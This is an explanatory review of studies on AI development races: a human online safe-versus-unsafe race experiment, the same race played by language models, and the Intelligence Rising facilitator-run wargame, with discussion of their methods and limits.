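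| | B plays safe | B plays unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| A plays safe | 1, 1 | 0.6, 2.4 |
| A plays unsafe | 2.4, 0.6 | 2, 2 |

This is the race from the section on endings. It had a 20% chance of stopping after the fifth round and after each later round. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied players got 50 each.

Only a winner or a tied player could suffer a setback, which wiped out everything that player had earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the player had chosen unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%. With a maximum risk of 60%, a winner who had chosen unsafe in half the rounds had a 30% chance of a setback.

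Domingos and Han recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that supplies paid research participants, and 340 finished. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a test on the rules. Participants earned £2 plus a bonus of up to £5, and the prize in the race was worth £2.

Before collecting data, Domingos and Han had registered the hypothesis that people would play safe more often at a maximum risk of 90% than at 60%. They found no difference. They then added the 10% treatment, in which people took somewhat more risks. These figures leave out the first round:

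| Maximum risk | Participants | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64.0% |
| 60% | 105 | 55.8% |
| 90% | 136 | 56.4% |

The 10% group differs from each of the others by about a third of a standard deviation, which is only just statistically significant. The difference is no longer significant in regressions that control for age, sex, nationality and attitude to risk. The 10% group also played later than the others, and 69% of its members were South African, compared with 23% in the 60% group.

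Domingos and Han had also expected people who like risk to play unsafe more often. Before the race, each participant chose one of six gambles, ranging from a certain 28 points to an even chance of 2 or 70. These choices did not predict how people played.

### Rivals' choices and falling behind

Since the data supported neither hypothesis, Domingos and Han looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices by 338 people. The clearest was that people tended to play unsafe after their rival had done so. In the main regression, a player who would choose unsafe half the time after a round in which both played safe would choose it about 65% of the time if the rival had played unsafe instead.

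A different regression in the paper allows for some pairs being more inclined to play unsafe throughout. In that regression, the chance rises only to 57%, and the increase falls just short of statistical significance. The lower estimate makes sense because in a pair of habitual risk-takers, one player's unsafe choices will often follow the other's even if neither is responding to the other.

The paper's title refers to another pattern, that players took more risks when they were behind. The next table shows what the main regression implies for a player who would choose unsafe half the time if the race were level:

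| What happened in the last round | Chance of unsafe play, one step behind | Chance of unsafe play, one step ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both played safe | 57% | 43% |
| Player safe, rival unsafe | 52% | 48% |
| Player unsafe, rival safe | 46% | 54% |
| Both played unsafe | 45% | 55% |

Falling behind is associated with more risk-taking only when the player has just played safe, and with less after an unsafe choice. The association in the top row is barely significant, and it stops being significant if the regression leaves out players' first-round choices. A real effect of falling behind may not show up in the bottom rows, because unsafe play moves a player ahead, so the leaders will include more people who were already inclined to take risks.

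Domingos and Han conclude that policy should aim to reduce competitive pressure. Their experiment supports this only indirectly, because every pair faced the same competition and, as they acknowledge, they varied only the risk.

### Observed play and the model's prediction

The rules make it possible to calculate what each plan was worth. These are A's expected payoffs if both players keep to one choice throughout:

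| Maximum risk | Both safe | A unsafe, B safe | Both unsafe | A safe, B unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 109.4 | 61.2 | 5.4 |
| 60% | 59 | 48.6 | 27.2 | 5.4 |
| 90% | 59 | 12.2 | 6.8 | 5.4 |

At 10%, playing unsafe is better whatever the rival does. At 60% and 90%, a player choosing between only these two plans does better by matching the rival, as in the coordination game from the first section.

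Players could do better still by mixing safe and unsafe rounds. Against a rival who always plays safe, a single unsafe round wins the race by half a step. In a nine-round race with a maximum risk of 90%, that round creates a 10% risk of a setback but raises the expected payoff from 59 to about 99. Against a rival who always plays unsafe, a player does better by losing on purpose. A player who starts safe and then plays unsafe finishes half a step behind, faces no risk and keeps 16.6 points, compared with 6.8 for playing unsafe in every round.

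Domingos and Han built a model with four strategies: always safe, always unsafe, and two that copy the rival's last choice, one after starting safe and the other after starting unsafe. *Humans Are More Diverse* (Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, 2026) reports the model's predictions when its simulated players, like those of Han and colleagues, strongly favour imitating higher earners. The model predicts unsafe play 99% of the time when the maximum risk is 10%, 98% when it is 60% and 2% when it is 90%.

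People's behaviour varied far less with the risk. Domingos and Han had to make imitation very weak to bring the model close to this behaviour. In the best-fitting version, when a simulated player compares itself with one who earns 50 points more, it copies that player only 62% of the time, against 50% for a coin toss. They also chose the four strategies after seeing the data, so the fit is not an independent test of the model.

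The instructions gave the average length of a race as ten rounds, but the correct figure is nine. The race can first end straight after round 5, so the expected number of further rounds is 1/0.2 − 1, or 4. Ten would be right if the race could first end after round 6. The 173 races averaged 9.56 rounds, and chance could explain the difference from nine.

Domingos and Han noticed the mistake only when they analysed the data. It probably made little difference, because the instructions gave the correct 20% chance of ending, and one more round would have raised the expected payoff of two safe players only from 59 to 60.

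### The same race played by language models

In August 2026, Pham and colleagues, including Domingos and Han, published a study in which language models played this race. A program kept score and, in each round, described the state of the race to the model and asked it to choose. In the main comparison, each of seven models played 30 races against copies of itself.

Over the first five rounds, people played unsafe 56% of the time. The models ranged from 17% for GPT-5-nano to 83% for Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Claude Sonnet 5 at 22% and Claude Opus 5 at 33%. Pham and colleagues give a breakdown by risk for the other five models, covering whole races:

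| Player | 10% maximum risk | 60% maximum risk | 90% maximum risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| People (from round 2) | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but the two GPT models did not. Claude Opus 5 changed its behavior the most, playing unsafe almost every time at 10% risk and almost never at 90%. Its average unsafe rate of 33% implies that it also played safe at 60%. These are the better choices for two players who each expect the other to choose as they do, because playing unsafe together beats playing safe together only at 10%. It is unclear from the results whether the model reasoned this way.

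GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average, but players with similar averages can behave differently. Pham and colleagues sorted the first five rounds of play into eleven common patterns. All eleven occurred among people, while more than half of GPT-5.4-nano's runs fitted none of them and every run by Claude Opus 5 fitted one of two. The models were less varied than people, but the study compared 340 different people with repeated runs of single models, and one person who played 60 races might also have been repetitive.

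It is unclear how well the seven models in the main comparison followed the race, because Pham and colleagues report no comprehension test for them. They did test Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an older and smaller model outside that comparison, with 685 questions. It recalled the rules correctly 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and calculated expected payoffs only 17% of the time.

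The wording of the task also affected play. Qwen never played unsafe when the prompt described a technology race, but it did so up to about a third of the time when the same rules came with other stories. Changing the prompt's description of the company's executive from most cautious to most daring raised unsafe play by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's measured taste for risk had no such effect on their play.

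### More than two companies

Pham and colleagues ran races with three, four and five companies using only GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano. The 180 races produced 6,120 choices:

| Model | Three companies | Four companies | Five companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 16% | 27% | 22% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 84% | 87% | 84% |

Unsafe play did not rise steadily with the number of companies. GPT-5.4-nano played unsafe much more often in these races than in its two-company races, where it did so about 55% of the time. But the payoffs also changed with the number of companies. All the companies share an income of 4 a round, and safe development costs each company 1 however many there are. If everyone plays safe, each company earns 1 a round in a two-company race, earns nothing in a four-company race, and loses 0.2 a round in a five-company race. The prompts were also longer, so Pham and colleagues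 do not attribute the results to group size alone.

Without a description of the executive, GPT-5-nano took more risks in these races when it was behind, playing unsafe 33% of the time when it was last and 20% when it was leading or tied for the lead. With the most daring descriptions, it played unsafe more often when leading (63%) than when last (50%). Pham and colleagues suspect that this reversal happened because frequent unsafe play had put those companies in the lead, a problem that also affects the human data.

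These results describe particular models given particular prompts. They would be useful to a company planning to take strategic advice from one of these models, since a sentence in the prompt about the executive's character could reverse the advice. They are not evidence of what AI companies will do, because the models had no money at stake and a real company's decision involves managers, investors, engineers and regulators.

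The human experiment has a similar limit, because its participants decided alone, within two minutes, for a few pounds. Its setbacks also affected only winners. A shared disaster would harm the losers too, so a player could not escape it by finishing just behind the winner.

### Intelligence Rising

A company that falls behind in a real race can work less safely, but it can also steal its rival's research, seek a merger or ask its government for help. Umpired games allow such moves. Players describe what they want to do, and a facilitator decides whether it succeeds, a step wargamers call adjudication.

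Intelligence Rising is a game of this kind about the development of advanced AI. It began as a free-form exercise in 2018, and a five-day workshop in Oxford in 2019 gave it a fixed structure. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024, almost 200 hours in total.

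Two teams usually play the governments of the United States and China, and two play technology companies such as Microsoft and Tencent. Each turn represents two years. A team divides its research effort among projects on a chart of possible advances. It also describes up to two other actions in its own words, and may keep these actions secret. All teams commit to their choices before seeing anyone else's. The facilitator then works out the results using dice and each team's scores for budget and for military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Each team has its own conditions for victory, and in some outcomes everyone loses.

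Most games had 8 to 12 players. Five took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, where many people worry about AI risk. The rest were for existing groups, including university courses, think tanks, student groups and two insurance companies. Four of these were for AI companies. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. About half of the games took place in Britain.

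Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe twelve patterns that recurred across the games. Players on all kinds of teams spied, and stolen research often changed the result late in the game. Several teams commonly reached the most advanced AI on the same final turn. In quite a few games, the side in second place attacked to stop the leader from reaching it. Players agreed to slow down or develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one party secretly broke the agreement. In around a third of the more recent games, China seized Taiwan's chip factories, which slowed AI development but didn't stop it.

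No team delayed deploying its most advanced system because of safety concerns, although facilitators offered the choice in almost every game and many players knew a lot about the dangers. Some players agreed to pause at an earlier stage, and those games often went better. A session that ends after a few hours may discourage waiting, since a team that delays at the end has no later turn to benefit from the delay.

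### The umpire's part in the result

The three facilitators helped to design the game, ran it and wrote the paper about it. They warn that their beliefs influenced what happened, and their description of the rules shows how this could produce several of the patterns:

| Reported pattern | Feature of the game that favours it |
|---|---|
| Governments respond too late | Companies keep causing new problems unless governments act in advance, and each team has only two policy actions a turn |
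| China nationalises AI companies more easily than the United States | Facilitators make the American team pass extra checks, which represent opposition in Congress or the courts |
| Parties break agreements | The facilitator may ask each party in secret whether it will comply or defect |
| AI advances very quickly | The designers set a faster pace than they themselves expected |

The designers may be right about all four. But if a facilitator makes nationalisation harder for the American team, a failed attempt to nationalise in the game is not new evidence that nationalisation is hard in America.

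Small differences in facilitators' judgement can add up over a game. Suppose a treaty has to survive four turns, and the facilitator rolls dice for it each turn. If one facilitator gives it a 90% chance per turn and another gives it 70%, it survives all four turns 66% of the time with the first and 24% with the second, even if the players behave identically.

Gruetzemacher and colleagues also had completed report forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied largely on memory for the rest. They describe most patterns with words such as "often" or "usually" rather than counts. They compared notes throughout, so their three accounts are not independent.

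An open list of moves also does not guarantee that players will think of the important ones. ChatGPT in particular was not foreseen in the game, and start-ups appeared only as outside shocks, although Gruetzemacher and colleagues later saw small firms produce many of the best systems. Players did extend the game in other ways, as when one asked for a separate way to represent computing power and the designers added it. This is discovery in Schipper's sense, because a possibility entered the game when somebody mentioned it.

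### Control and openness

The experiments and the umpired games leave different things open:

| | Online race with people | Same race with language models | Intelligence Rising |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible moves | Two | Two | Anything the facilitator accepts |
| What decides the result | A program | A program | A facilitator and dice |
| Amount of play | 173 races | 210 races in the main comparison | 43 games |
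| Can others repeat it? | Yes, with new participants | Yes, while the model is available | Only loosely |
| Main weakness | Small stakes and no shared disaster | Play depends heavily on wording | The facilitator's beliefs affect the result |

Domingos and Han used fixed rules, so they could change the maximum risk while keeping everything else the same, and they found that their hypothesis had failed. Intelligence Rising has no equivalent test because any two games differ in their players, proposals, rulings and dice rolls, and nobody can tell which of these caused a different ending.

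But the online race could show only how people choose between two moves. Its players could not talk to each other, so it could not show whether they would have negotiated a slowdown. The umpired games are better for finding out what competitors might try, but they don't reliably show how often each move would occur or succeed.

Both methods suggest that competitors who fall behind become more dangerous. The agreement is encouraging but weak, because the effect in the online race was small and depended on the previous round, and Intelligence Rising was set up so that the team in second place stood to lose the game.

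Several facilitators could rule separately on the same proposed move to show how much the result depends on the umpire. Large wargames already use a group of adjudicators, called a white cell. Experimenters could also borrow moves that recur in umpired games. Domingos and Han suggest adding monitoring, commitments or a coordinated slowdown to their race. If players could pay to inspect a rival or offer it a binding pause, the experiment would include some of the bargaining seen in Intelligence Rising, and a program would still decide the result.
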